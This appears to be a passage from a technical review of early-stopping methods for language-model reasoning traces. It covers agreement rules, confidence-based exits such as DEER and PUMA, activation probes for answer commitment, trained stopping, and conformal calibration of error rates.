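| Even or odd, reworded prompt | 5 | 0.65 | 2 | 29 of 29 | 7.1 | 4.7 |
| Even or odd, other answer words | 8 | 0.75 | 1 | 28 of 29 | 5.9 | 4.2 |
| Comparison of two sums | 5 | 0.35 | 1 | 17 of 19 | 18.1 | 13.7 |

These results are good, but the samples are small. Even 29 matches out of 29 are compatible with an error rate of almost 10%. A bigger problem is that the paper doesn't define progress for these rules. If progress means the same thing as in the paper's plots, it depends on where the answer will begin, which isn't available to a live monitor.

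The average alarm also came earlier than the average commitment time. For the three rules with margins of 5 or 8, this suggests that the leading answer sometimes changed after the alarm and then changed back. The comparison is rough because the commitment figures cover all traces, while the alarm figures cover only the held-out ones. If the inference is right, some alarms that returned the final answer were still false alarms.

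### The first agreement

Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026) ran the most thorough test of agreement in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*. They generated one trace per problem, froze it, and then forced answers from its prefixes. The forced answers were never added to the trace, so every stopping rule was tested on the same reasoning, and the rest of the trace showed what each stop would have cut off.

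One experiment used DeepSeek-7B to generate three traces for each of the 500 MATH-500 problems, forcing an answer every 64 tokens. In 1,477 of the 1,500 traces, the model at some point gave the same answer three times in a row without hedging words. The first such answer was correct 50.5% of the time, whereas the finished traces were correct 90.7% of the time.

Those figures measure correctness, but another count is directly relevant to commitment. In 736 traces, three consecutive forced answers agreed at some point on an answer that differed from the final one. The first agreement came then or earlier, so it was a false alarm in at least 49% of all traces, if both counts used the same criteria. Of the 736, 84% ended with a correct answer.

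The first agreement also tends to come very early. Mo and colleagues repeated the analysis with two models and three sets of competition problems, this time allowing hedging words. Half of the first agreements came within the first tenth of the trace. These were correct 27.5% of the time, compared with 85.2% at completion. The few that formed between 40% and 60% of the way through were correct 77% of the time.

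### Answers that depend on the question's wording

Early forced answers often change with the wording of the request, which suggests that they don't reflect a settled preference. Mo and colleagues forced answers from the same prefixes with two different phrases. The answers differed 54% of the time in the first tenth of the trace and 16% of the time in the final third. Over the whole trace, the two phrases differed in accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, so the disagreement doesn't come from one phrase working badly.

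In one geometry problem, the forced answer was 0 for the first 27 readings, up to token 1,728 of a 3,683-token trace. The model later reached the correct answer, −24/25. In another trace, the question was what fraction of 2 feet is 3 inches. The question was not multiple choice, yet every forced answer from token 384 to token 1,600 was the letter D. The correct answer, 1/8, appeared only at the last reading.

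Two annotators examined 134 wrong answers on which forced answers had agreed. In 57% of them, the model hadn't settled on the answer. Another 19% were answers, such as the letter D, that came from the format of the request. The model had settled on a wrong answer in only 25%. These proportions may not hold for stricter rules, because the cases came from one model under a short agreement window, where unsettled answers are most common.

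Mo and colleagues suggest requiring that the model give the same answer to two differently worded requests, though they didn't test this. This check should filter out some placeholders, but it requires twice as many forced answers.

### Waiting for longer agreement

One remedy is to require more readings to agree before stopping. The next table shows the results when Mo and colleagues widened the window on 3,420 traces, with readings 128 tokens apart. The saving is calculated after subtracting the tokens spent on forced answers.

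| Answers that must agree, W | Traces stopped | Stops where the final answer differed | Net tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,167 | 60.3% | 91.8% |
| 3 | 3,037 | 33.7% | 75.9% |
| 5 | 2,888 | 20.5% | 59.7% |
| 12 | 2,045 | 10.6% | 32.0% |
| 24 | 887 | 7.0% | 12.9% |
| 30 | 611 | 7.2% | 8.2% |

At W = 12, the forced answer has stayed the same for about 1,400 tokens, but it still differs from the final answer in one in nine stops. From W = 24 to W = 30, the number of stops with a mismatch falls from about 62 to 44, but the total number of stops falls by the same proportion, so the mismatch rate doesn't improve.

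Of the 216 stops at W = 12 where the final answer differed from the answer at the stop, 155 came before the model corrected a wrong answer, 45 replaced one wrong answer with another, and 16 kept a correct answer that the model would later have abandoned. Mo and colleagues acknowledge that some imbalance was inevitable because 93% of the traces ended correctly, which left far more correct answers to lose than to gain. But a monitor meant to detect commitment was wrong in all 216 cases, including the 16 that improved accuracy.

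### Why repeated readings are not independent votes

Agreement is better evidence when the answers come from separate runs, as they do in self-consistency. If a model gets a yes-or-no question wrong in 40% of runs, three independent runs will all be wrong only 6.4% of the time. But three forced answers from one trace may all repeat the same early mistake, so the chance that all three are wrong can be close to 40%.

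Agreement between runs means that separate lines of reasoning reached the same answer, while agreement within a trace means only that one line of reasoning hasn't changed its answer recently. Mo and colleagues argue this from the structure of the readings and didn't run an experiment that varied the dependence between them. But their 27 repetitions of 0 illustrate the problem clearly, since the later readings added almost no information to the first.

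### A search through 3,520 rules

Mo and colleagues tested whether better settings could make agreement a workable stopping rule. They tried 3,520 combinations of window size, required share of agreement, spacing between readings, minimum trace length and filters on the answers. They set three acceptance gates in advance, each with a maximum loss of accuracy and a minimum net saving. A rule also had to save tokens in at least 70% or 80% of the 18 test environments, which combined two models, three problem sets and three random seeds. They recorded this plan beforehand in their own code repository rather than with an outside registry.

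DEER passed all three gates on the development problems, while no agreement rule passed any. The table compares DEER with the agreement rules that lost the least accuracy at each required saving.

| Gate | Maximum loss (points) | Minimum saving | Smallest loss with agreement (points) | Loss with DEER (points) | Saving with DEER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 1.0 | 10% | 2.7 | 0.3 | 28.2% |
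| Balanced | 2.0 | 20% | 6.2 | 1.0 | 29.6% |
| Token-efficient | 3.5 | 30% | 11.8 | 2.8 | 31.9% |

Only 40 agreement rules stayed within the conservative limit on lost accuracy, and none saved more than 0.2% of the tokens. No rule passed even without counting the tokens used for the forced answers.

The complete failure is partly due to how the gates were set up. Every environment had equal weight, but the AIME environments had only six development problems each, so one lost answer there lowers the overall average by 0.93 points, almost the whole conservative allowance. When Mo and colleagues weighted all problems equally, the best agreement rule within that allowance saved 9.1% of the tokens, just short of the required 10%. The rules also did unusually badly on the development problems. Of the 478 rules that passed the conservative gate on the training problems, 364 passed it on the test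 problems, but none passed it on the development problems.

The gap between the two signals is more robust than the count of zero. On the training and development problems together, the best agreement rule lost 6.0 points of accuracy at a 28% saving, while DEER lost 0.5. At a 33% saving, the agreement rule lost 8.3 points and DEER lost 2.0.

### Confidence at a boundary

DEER checks confidence rather than agreement, and it checks at boundaries rather than at fixed intervals. Mo and colleagues tested each change separately. Within the one-point limit, agreement saved at most 0.2% of the tokens at fixed intervals and 3.9% at DEER's boundaries. Confidence saved 13.9% at fixed intervals and 28.3% at the boundaries. Checking at boundaries reduces the overhead of monitoring, but most of the improvement in accuracy comes from using confidence.

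The threshold has to be very high. DEER lost 0.3 points of accuracy at a threshold of 0.995, 5.9 points at 0.95, and 11.4 points at 0.90, while the token saving rose only from 28% to 43%. Thresholds chosen on the development problems carried over to two new models. DEER gained 0.2 points on a 32-billion-parameter model while saving 32% of the tokens, and lost 0.7 points on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model while saving 27%.

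These tests cover only competition maths, and DEER is less reliable elsewhere. In a reproduction by Min and colleagues on the GPQA-Diamond science questions, DEER used 17% more tokens than full traces with DeepSeek-7B and more than four times as many with an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model. Generating repeated trial answers can use more tokens than stopping early saves. Xu and colleagues also found DEER less accurate than CUSUM at similar savings.

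*When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) explains that Qwen3 models tended to be overconfident, so DEER's original set-up also required the model to generate the end-of-thinking marker itself after giving the trial answer. In a test on MATH-500, a rule that used only this requirement was more accurate than one that used only confidence.

These results measure accuracy, so they don't show how often the answer would have changed after one of DEER's alarms.

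### Agreement as one condition among several

Agreement can still help when another signal decides where to look for it. Min and colleagues combine the two in a system called PUMA, which monitors whether the reasoning itself has begun to repeat. A small embedding model converts each step of the trace into a vector. If the vector is similar enough to that of the step before, PUMA marks the step as redundant and forces an answer there. It does the same at the next redundant step, and then exits if

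C₁ > 0.98, A₂ = A₁ and C₂ ≥ C₁ − 0.03,

where A₁ and A₂ are the two forced answers and C₁ and C₂ are the model's confidence in them. A fallback called the Loop Breaker can end traces of more than 50 steps that keep repeating themselves, if an earlier forced answer had a confidence of at least 0.8.

Across five models, PUMA saved an average of 26% of tokens without reducing average accuracy. Min and colleagues also tested PUMA on DeepSeek-7B with one component removed at a time.

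| Version | Average accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| Full traces | 58.0% | 0% |
| Complete PUMA | 60.2% | 35.6% |
| Without the redundancy check | 56.1% | 46.0% |
| Without the agreement check | 57.3% | 37.8% |
| Without the confidence check | 53.7% | 55.3% |
| Without the Loop Breaker | 59.2% | 22.6% |

Removing the agreement check lowered accuracy by 2.9 points and saved only another 2.2% of the tokens. Requiring agreement before stopping therefore seems useful, even though agreement alone is a poor reason to stop. The accuracy loss is small relative to the noise, because two of the five problem sets have only 30 problems, and one answer in either of them moves the average by 0.67 points. PUMA's gain over full traces comes entirely from those two sets.

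Depending on the model, 53% to 68% of the Loop Breaker's exits were on traces where the answer was wrong with or without the early exit. These exits save tokens without affecting accuracy, though some may still be false alarms.

### When the inserted marker doesn't end the reasoning

When a stopping rule triggers, the software often inserts the end-of-thinking marker and lets the model write its answer, but the model may keep reasoning. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, measured how often a model later generated a second marker, using four models and five problem sets. With QwQ-32B, this happened in 34% of traces under DEER and 23% under Dynasor. With a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the rates were 16% and 28%. The rates were below 3% for the other two models, one of which also had 14 billion parameters, so size alone doesn't explain the difference.

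The text before the second marker looked like ordinary reasoning and often contained the word "Wait", which almost never appeared after the marker. For the DeepSeek model with DEER on MATH-500, a second marker never appeared when the model had ended its reasoning unprompted. It appeared most often, about 40% of the time, when early exit had removed at least 90% of the reasoning. *Stop Spinning Wheels* (Wei, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a related pattern, in which models that stop partway through their reasoning write longer answers to compensate.

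This extra text can cancel much of the saving. On average over the five problem sets, DEER cut QwQ-32B's reasoning by 44%, from 4,868 tokens to 2,707. But the text after the marker grew from 636 tokens to 2,282, so the total fell by only 9%.

Koh and colleagues suspected that the inserted marker had too little influence on the tokens that followed. They tested this by increasing its weight in the model's attention mechanism, which determines how much each new token draws on earlier ones. For the DeepSeek model under DEER, the share of traces with a second marker fell from 16% to 4%, and average accuracy rose from 73.3% to 75.1%. But on the MATH-500 traces where the model had originally resumed reasoning, accuracy fell from 91.9% to 79.8%, so at least some of the extra reasoning was evidently correcting answers that weren't ready. A simpler remedy was to insert a phrase announcing the answer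 before the marker, which cut second markers to 0.1% of traces with an average accuracy of 74.6%.

Resumed reasoning may also help explain why Dynasor's results vary so much. Its default setting lost 56 to 70 points of accuracy in Mo and colleagues' reproduction, but in Koh and colleagues' experiments it lost at most about 10 points and gained one with QwQ-32B. The two studies used different models, problems and settings, and they also scored different answers. Mo and colleagues scored the short forced answer on which the readings had agreed, whereas Koh and colleagues let the model write freely after the marker, which gave it a chance to correct a premature stop.

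## Detectors learned from labelled traces

Researchers chose the signals in the stopping rules above by hand, but they can instead label finished traces in hindsight and train a detector to predict the labels from the model's activations. The detector tested in most detail signalled too early on 2% to 16% of competition maths traces, depending on the model. It is less clear what such detectors respond to, because activations also carry information about the words the model is about to write.

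### Three labels for each sentence

Scalena and colleagues label each sentence in a reasoning trace by forcing the model to answer immediately after it. They set a threshold τ halfway between the first and last confidence readings. If the model's confidence in the forced answer is at or below τ, they label the sentence "no guess". If it is above τ, they label the sentence "final guess" when the forced answer matches the model's final answer and "temporary guess" when it doesn't.

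In the following invented trace, confidence is 0.30 before any reasoning and 0.90 at the end, so τ is 0.60.

| Step | Forced answer | Confidence | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.35 | no guess |
| 2 | A | 0.62 | final guess |
| 3 | B | 0.65 | temporary guess |
| 4 | B | 0.45 | no guess |
| 5 | A | 0.80 | final guess |
| 6 | A | 0.85 | final guess |
| 7 | A | 0.90 | final guess |

The answer changes for the last time at step 5, which is also where confidence jumps most. But step 2 counts as a final guess too, because the label doesn't require the answer to last. A probe that reproduced every label perfectly would raise a false alarm there if one prediction were enough. Scalena and colleagues therefore wait for k final-guess predictions in a row:

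alarm time = min { i : the predictions at steps i − k + 1, …, i are all "final guess" }.

With k = 2, the perfect probe raises its alarm at step 6, one step after commitment.

Datta and colleagues use a looser label, which is positive whenever the current forced answer matches the final one, whatever the confidence. Step 1 would then be positive as well. *Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents* (2026) trains the stopping decision as a whole, without changing the reasoning model. If a small "stop head" halts with probability pₜ at checkpoint t, the chance that it first halts there is

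qₜ = pₜ · Π (1 − pⱼ), multiplied over all j < t,

and training maximizes Σ qₜγᵗyₜ, where yₜ scores the action the agent would take at checkpoint t and γ, which is below 1, penalizes waiting. Suppose that yₜ is 1 whenever the current answer matches the final one, and γ is 0.9. In the invented trace, halting at step 1 earns 0.9 and halting at step 5 earns only 0.59. An objective like this favours stopping at the first match, even if the model is about to change its answer.

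### The attention probe

The probe that Scalena and colleagues train reads the activations at the last token of each sentence, taken from one layer of the model. Let hⱼ be the normalized activations for sentence j, and let m be the number of recent sentences the probe can use. For sentence i, the probe computes

αᵢⱼ ∝ exp(a · hⱼ) for i − m < j ≤ i,

cᵢ = Σ αᵢⱼ V hⱼ, summed over those sentences,

prediction = softmax(U · ReLU[cᵢ, L hᵢ]).

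The first line gives each recent sentence a weight, and the weights sum to one. The second combines the sentences into a summary. The third puts this summary beside the activations for the current sentence and converts the result into probabilities for the three labels. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training adjusts only a, V, L and U.

Scalena and colleagues trained a probe for each model on half of the MATH-500 problems and kept other problems for testing. They also tested each probe, without retraining, on AIME 2025, GPQA-Diamond and the ZebraLogic logic puzzles. Layers near the end of the network usually worked best. The last token's activations worked better than an average over the window in almost every comparison.

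### Alarms on three models

The table shows the results with k = 2. An early alarm is one that comes before the largest jump in confidence. Ranges cover the three problem sets that the probe wasn't trained on.

| Model | Problems | Detected | Early alarms | Misses | Median delay | Median tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | MATH-500 | 92% | 6% | 0% | 9% | 35% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Other sets | 69–97% | 3–20% | 0% | 3–23% | 6–35% |
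| gemma-4-26B | MATH-500 | 62% | 16% | 25% | 30% | 55% |
| gemma-4-26B | Other sets | 98–99% | 0% | 1–2% | 25–36% | 40–44% |
| Qwen3-14B | MATH-500 | 98% | 2% | 0% | 19% | 48% |
| Qwen3-14B | Other sets | 78–98% | 0–21% | 0–2% | 5–47% | 13–55% |

The unit of delay is uncertain. The paper's caption gives it as a number of steps, but the text defines it as a fraction of the trace. The percent signs in the table suggest that it is a fraction. The difference matters because a delay of 9 steps would be 30% of a 30-sentence trace.

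The paper's detection rate probably counts every alarm that wasn't early, however late it came. The paper defines the rate as the share of traces with an alarm at the boundary or within two steps after it, but that can't be right for Qwen3-14B. If 98% of alarms came within two steps, the median delay couldn't be 19 steps, and it could be 19% of the trace only if typical traces had about ten sentences. The detected, early and missed shares also add up to about 100% in nearly every configuration the paper reports, which leaves no room for late alarms. The probe raised its alarm exactly at the boundary in 27% of gpt-oss-20b's traces on MATH-500, 15% of gemma's and 4% of Qwen3-14B's.

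The gemma results on MATH-500 conflict with an appendix to the same paper. In the main table, the probe detects 62% of commitments, with 16% early alarms and 25% misses. In the appendix, the configuration that Scalena and colleagues say they adopted detects 95%, with 5% early alarms and no misses, also at k = 2. They don't explain the difference, and it would be odd for the probe to do so much worse on the problems it was trained for than on three unfamiliar sets. For gpt-oss-20b, the two sets of figures nearly agree.

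The appendix also suggests that some of the good results depend on a lucky choice of settings. For Qwen3-14B, early alarms occurred in 5% of traces with a window of 64, but in 16% with 32 and 20% with 128 at the same layer. Scalena and colleagues seem to have picked the best configuration using the same test traces they used to report its performance, which would inflate its results. The other problem sets give a fairer test, and early alarms there reached 21%.

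### The price of waiting for more predictions

Raising k preserves more accuracy but saves fewer tokens. On MATH-500, gpt-oss-20b with k = 1 saved 39% of the tokens and kept 89% of its full-trace accuracy of 80%, a loss of about 9 percentage points. With k = 5, it saved 26% and kept 98%, a loss of about 2 points. The probe's predictions aren't independent, because neighbouring ones share most of their window.

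The probe did better than cutting every trace at a fixed percentage of its length, which a live system couldn't do because it doesn't know the final length in advance. A fixed token limit is a fairer comparison. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) compares such a limit with a small classifier that uses the forced answers and their probabilities instead of activations. Over 15 combinations of model and problem set, the classifier saved an average of 22.7% of the tokens and the fixed limit saved 20.5%. The classifier did better than the limit on free-form maths with Qwen3 models, but worse on average on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU-Pro.

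Datta and colleagues tested a linear probe on the activations of Qwen3-4B. It saved 500 tokens per query with an accuracy loss of less than 2%, and on numerical problems it saved 1,000 tokens with a loss of about 4%. One probe trained on all four kinds of task did about as well as separate probes. However, they compared the probe only with stopping at random. In many multiple-choice traces, the forced answer never changes, so stopping at any point loses no accuracy.

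Logic puzzles were the hardest case for the attention probe. On ZebraLogic, early exit lowered gpt-oss-20b's accuracy from 97% to 86% while saving only 6% of the tokens. Temporary guesses are especially common on these puzzles, so the probe may have mistaken some for final answers. Scalena and colleagues don't report how often that happened.

### Reading the next candidate instead of the final one

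When a model compares several candidate answers, it writes their names in its reasoning trace. Just before it writes a name, its activations must contain the information needed to produce it. A probe trained to predict the final answer could succeed partly by predicting the next name, because near the end of a trace the next name is often the final answer.

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, separated these possibilities by training two copies of a small probe, or "reader", on the same activations. One learned to predict the next candidate the model would name, and the other the final answer. The main task, DecisionDepth, uses synthetic puzzles with several interchangeable candidates. Qwen3.5-4B wrote out its working as ordinary text, with its thinking mode switched off, and solved 98.7% of the puzzles.

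Han and colleagues took the activations at the token just before the model first named a wrong candidate, and kept only correct traces in which this happened before it named the right one. On 353 traces, the reader identified the next candidate with an accuracy of 0.966, against a chance level of 0.234. It identified the final answer with an accuracy of 0.221, against a chance level of 0.186. To compare the two, they subtract chance from each:

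(0.966 − 0.234) − (0.221 − 0.186) ≈ 0.70.

The gap for Llama-3.1-8B was 0.58. In Qwen3.5-4B, the next candidate was also much easier to read at three earlier layers, so the result wasn't limited to the last layer.

The probe's accuracy in predicting the final answer rose from 0.182 sixteen tokens before the model wrote that answer in its conclusion to 0.393 four tokens before and 0.857 one token before. At one token before, the probe may have been detecting the next word, so the last figure alone does not establish that the model had just decided.

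The high score for the next candidate is unsurprising, because Han and colleagues chose positions where the activations had to carry that information. The near-chance score for the final answer is more informative, but it doesn't show that the activations lacked information about that answer. Han and colleagues tested the reader's sensitivity by adding an artificial signal for the right answer to the activations. At one-tenth strength, accuracy rose to 0.317, so the reader could detect a fairly weak signal of that kind. It could still have missed a weaker one, or one that the model encodes differently. The experiment also doesn't cover wrong final answers or traces that never name a wrong candidate early.

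In another exploratory test, Han and colleagues replaced the activations just before one candidate's name with those from just before another's. The model then named the second candidate 70% of the time, but its final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without the replacement. Information that a probe can read at that point can therefore control the next name with little visible effect on the final answer.

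### The opposite result on multiple-choice questions

The order reversed when Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, with thinking mode on, on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. This reader could attend to the whole trace so far. They scored it at positions where the next option letter appeared within 64 tokens and differed from the final answer. Across 467 questions, its accuracy exceeded the baseline by 0.628 for the final answer and by 0.230 for the next letter.

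The reader could identify the final answer before the model had mentioned any option, with an accuracy 0.402 above the baseline, so it wasn't just reading the next letter or copying an earlier one. It also predicted the model's choice when that choice was wrong, which a commitment monitor needs to do. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the reader gave the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer 11.5%.

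This result shows that, at least in this setting, a probe can predict the final answer well before it appears. It doesn't show when the model commits to that answer, because every position in a trace is labelled with the same final answer. A probe can therefore score well by predicting which option the model will probably choose, even if the model hasn't committed yet. In the Python example from Boppana and colleagues, a probe trained on final answers was 90% confident just before the model changed its answer.

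The cause of the reversal is unknown, because the model, task, positions and reader all changed together. Han and colleagues tried to separate them by running two models on both tasks, but the next-candidate readers didn't train reliably on DecisionDepth. In an exploratory run, Qwen3.5-4B also favoured the final answer on MMLU at one of the two layers tested. The same model therefore produced both orders, which suggests that the choice of model doesn't fully explain the reversal.

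The objection applies only indirectly to the attention probe, which predicts whether a guess is final, not which candidate it is, and so can't succeed by reading a name. But the probe could respond to signs that the model is about to state a result. Those signs would be useful in many maths traces but misleading before a temporary guess. Training on temporary guesses as a separate class should discourage the probe from relying on them. Han and colleagues describe the commitment boundary as a finding about lettered multiple-choice questions, but Scalena and colleagues trained on maths problems with free-form answers, where models often write down intermediate candidates. The emission control would therefore be worth running on those problems.

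Scalena and colleagues don't include a baseline classifier that reads only the text, so their results don't show how much the activations add to what the model has already written. The comparison matters because *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that, when models generate answers in the usual way, a simple baseline using ten features of the visible answer text matched or beat probes on activations.

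### Training the model's own stopping decision

*Settle* (Brown, Fu and Russell, 2026) trains the reasoning model itself to write its end-of-thinking marker at the right time. It forces answers at up to 40 points in each finished trace, and labels a point "stop" only if its answer and every later one match the last. This label comes closer to commitment than the final-guess label does. In one trace about a pie chart, the forced answer was 107° after 1,235 tokens, changed to 106°, and returned to 107° for good by token 1,573, where the first "stop" label appears.

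Let p be the probability of the marker at a labelled point, and let y be 1 for "stop" and 0 for "continue". The loss at that point is

−[w · y · log p + (1 − y) · log(1 − p)].

A second term keeps the model's predictions elsewhere close to those of the original model. Without this term, accuracy fell almost to zero, because the model repeated the marker or never gave an answer.

The weight w makes the model cautious. If the answer at some point has a probability s of being stable, the value of p that minimizes the expected loss is

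p = ws / (ws + 1 − s).

With w = 0.10, the setting Brown and colleagues mainly use, a 50% chance of stability gives p ≈ 0.09, and a 90% chance gives p ≈ 0.47. Even when p is low at each point, the chance of stopping early grows over many points. If the model sampled directly from these probabilities, it would stop about 61% of the time within ten consecutive points that each had a 50% chance of stability.

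Training on 1,000 traces from 50 problems cut Qwen3-4B's average response on MATH-500 from 4,829 tokens to 2,904, and accuracy fell from 95.2% to 94.7%. Teaching the model to imitate the same traces, cut off at their first stable answer, gave an accuracy of 87.5%, compared with 93.6% for Settle with w = 0.25 at nearly the same length (about 2,350 tokens).

The same setting of w = 0.10 saved tokens on every other benchmark, but its effect on accuracy varied. Accuracy rose by 3.8 points on OlympiadBench and fell by 3.7 points on Minerva, two other sets that include hard quantitative problems.

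### How close the learned stop comes to hindsight

Stable correct answers often appear early. In 88% of Qwen3-4B's traces on MATH-500, there was a point before the end from which every forced answer was correct. In those traces, the median position of this point was 21% of the way through. The median was 19% for Qwen3-8B and 32% for an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model.

Brown and colleagues also calculated the effect of stopping each trace at that point. This hindsight rule needs the correct answer and the rest of the trace. If a trace never reaches a stable correct answer, it runs to the end. The next table compares the rule with Settle on Qwen3-4B. When a response reached the token limit, the model had to answer immediately.

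| Rule | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 95.2% | 4,829 |
| Settle, w = 0.10 | 94.7% | 2,904 |
| Settle, w = 0.25 | 93.7% | 2,356 |
| Settle, w = 0.25, weaker tie to the original model | 93.1% | 2,057 |
| Hindsight stop | 95.4% | 2,065 |

With w = 0.10, Settle saves about 70% as many tokens as the hindsight stop, but it uses 41% more tokens than the hindsight stop and is 0.7 points less accurate. The most aggressive version matches the hindsight length but loses 2.3 points of accuracy.

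The comparison is approximate because the hindsight figures come from one separately sampled trace per problem. The hindsight rule also takes a short forced answer, while Settle's token count includes the full response after the marker, so part of the gap may not come from stopping late. A commitment detector could save more tokens than the hindsight rule, because a perfect one would stop when the model has settled on a wrong answer, while the hindsight rule runs to the end.

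Settle changes the model, so it doesn't show how well a separate monitor could work. Brown and colleagues also trained a separate controller, a small recurrent network, on the original model's activations with the same labels. With the controller at its main setting, the model used 4,038 tokens and was 90.5% accurate, counting only answers that the model or the controller finished within the limit. By the same count, the original model scored 93.9% and Settle 94.4%. Raising the controller's threshold to 0.9999 raised accuracy to 93.4% but saved almost no tokens. The controller may have been at a disadvantage because it was trained on readings at paragraph breaks and similar points but took readings every 128 tokens when used.

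In the closest test of commitment itself, Brown and colleagues compared the probabilities that Settle and the original model gave to the marker on the same prefixes of the original model's finished traces. They measured the AUC, the chance that a score ranks a random prefix with a stable correct answer above a random prefix without one. Settle's probability had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.53 for the original model's and 0.62 for a predictor that used only the number of tokens so far.

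Much of that success comes from distinguishing answers that are correct now from answers that aren't. Among prefixes of equal length whose current answer was already correct, Settle's AUC was 0.70 (95% interval 0.62 to 0.76), while the original model scored 0.50, no better than chance. Settle had therefore learned something about which correct answers would last, but it still misranked about 30% of the pairs in which only one prefix had a lasting answer.

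## Error guarantees from calibration on finished traces

Developers can limit a monitor's error rate without modelling how its readings change when the language model commits to an answer. They run the monitor on finished traces, count its errors at each threshold, and choose a threshold with a provably low error rate on new traces from the same source. Four studies have calibrated stopping rules this way. Depending on the study, the guarantee limits wrong answers, lost correct answers, wrongly stopped traces or a probe's prediction errors. None limits errors in detecting answer commitment, although the same methods could.

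### Learn-then-Test

CUSUM's guarantee requires knowing the distribution of readings before commitment, and it can fail when readings depend on each other. Calibration avoids both problems by treating a whole trace as one observation. The monitor either makes an error on a trace or doesn't, no matter how the readings within it are related. If the traces are drawn independently from one source, the number of errors follows a binomial distribution.

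Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat the choice of threshold as a series of hypothesis tests. The user sets a limit α on the error rate and a probability δ that the limit may fail to hold. For each threshold λ, the null hypothesis is that the true error rate R(λ) exceeds α. If the monitor makes k errors on n traces, the p-value is

p = P(Bin(n, α) ≤ k),

the probability of so few errors if the true rate were exactly α. A small p-value certifies the threshold. Here is an invented example with 100 traces and α = δ = 0.05.

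| Confidence needed to stop | Errors | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0 | 0.006 | certified |
| 0.97 | 1 | 0.037 | certified |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.037 | certified |
| 0.90 | 3 | 0.258 | fails, and testing stops |
| 0.85 | – | – | not tested |

Şenol's formula gives a 95% upper limit of about 3% on the error rate of a threshold that makes no errors in 100 traces. At α = 0.05, a threshold with one error still passes, but one with two errors has a p-value of 0.118 and fails.

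Testing several thresholds makes it more likely that an unsafe one passes by luck. The simplest correction divides δ by the number of thresholds. With five thresholds, each would need a p-value of at most 0.01, so only 0.99 would pass. The table instead uses fixed-sequence testing, which goes from the most cautious threshold to the least cautious and stops at the first failure. The order has to be set before anyone looks at the calibration data. Every test can then use the full δ, because an unsafe threshold can be certified only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes, and the probability of that is at most δ. The guarantee is

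P(R(λ) ≤ α for every certified λ) ≥ 1 − δ,

so the user can pick whichever certified threshold saves the most tokens.

The saving depends on the details of the test. Dong and colleagues' learned rule saved an average of 22.7% when they tested thresholds in sequence, but only 13.8% when they corrected for every threshold. Replacing the exact binomial p-value with a cruder inequality reduced the saving to 0.9%.

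### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, limit the expected loss on a new trace instead. If R̂(λ) is the average loss on the calibration traces and B is the largest possible loss, they choose the least cautious λ for which

n/(n + 1) · R̂(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α.

When each trace counts as either 0 or 1, the condition becomes (k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α, where k is the number of errors in n traces. With 100 traces and α = 0.05, it allows four errors, whereas Learn-then-Test allows one.

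The extra 1 stands for the new trace, which the rule counts as an error, the worst case. If the traces are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss is at most their average loss.

This guarantee is weaker because its expectation is taken over both the calibration data and the new observation (*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, 2024). An unlucky calibration set can therefore give a threshold with a true error rate well above 5%, as long as the average across calibration sets stays within 5%. But the method needs less data. It can certify a 5% limit with 19 error-free traces, while Learn-then-Test needs 59 at δ = 0.05.

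Conformal risk control also requires that the loss on a trace never rises as the threshold becomes more cautious. Early exit can break this condition. In the eight-step trace that went A, B, then A for the remaining steps, stopping at step 1 returns the final answer, but waiting until step 2 returns B. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without the condition, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum. They fix this by assigning each threshold the largest loss that the trace incurs at that threshold or any more cautious one. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) takes a more general approach, deriving the guarantee from the stability of the algorithm that picks the threshold. Learn-then-Test doesn't need the condition.

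The remedy could be used to certify commitment. Suppose the loss is 1 when the answer at the stop differs from the final answer. After the remedy, a stop at step 1 of the example also has a loss of 1, because a more cautious threshold could have stopped at step 2. If every later step is the stopping point for some threshold, the adjusted loss is 1 exactly when the alarm is false, meaning that it comes before the last change of answer. A developer could also count false alarms directly, without the remedy, since delaying an alarm can't turn a valid one into a false one. Either method would limit the share of traces with a false alarm.

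### Wrong answers and lost correct answers

*Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) limits the rate of wrong answers. Its rule stops a trace when a signal such as confidence passes an upper threshold, and an error is a wrong answer at that point. The rule also stops a trace when the signal is below a lower threshold, to abandon questions the model seems unable to solve. The lower threshold rises during the trace, so confidence has to keep rising for the trace to continue.

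The loss for giving up is the share of the remaining steps, including the current one, at which a forced answer would have been correct. If the rule gives up at step 5 of 10 and a forced answer would have been correct only at steps 9 and 10, the loss is 2/6, or about 0.33, even though full reasoning would have solved the question. A limit on this loss therefore lets the rule give up on solvable questions at a higher rate when the model would solve them late.

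Wang and colleagues add a correction to the measured error to allow for the small calibration sample. They tested it with Qwen3-8B on AIME problems, using 40 random splits with 50 calibration problems each. Without the correction, the error on the test problems often exceeded the target, but with it the error stayed below the target. When the procedure could also choose among signals, it consistently selected an activation probe for Qwen3-8B, the only model for which they had trained one. The lower threshold saved tokens at similar accuracy when at least half of the questions were unsolvable, but added little when three-quarters were solvable. The method assumes that risk changes steadily with the thresholds, and the researchers acknowledge that it loses some rigour by choosing the two thresholds one after the other.

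A limit on wrong answers also penalizes early exit for questions the model would have got wrong anyway. Dong and colleagues instead count an error only if full reasoning gives the correct answer and early exit doesn't. Accuracy can't drop by more than the rate of these errors.

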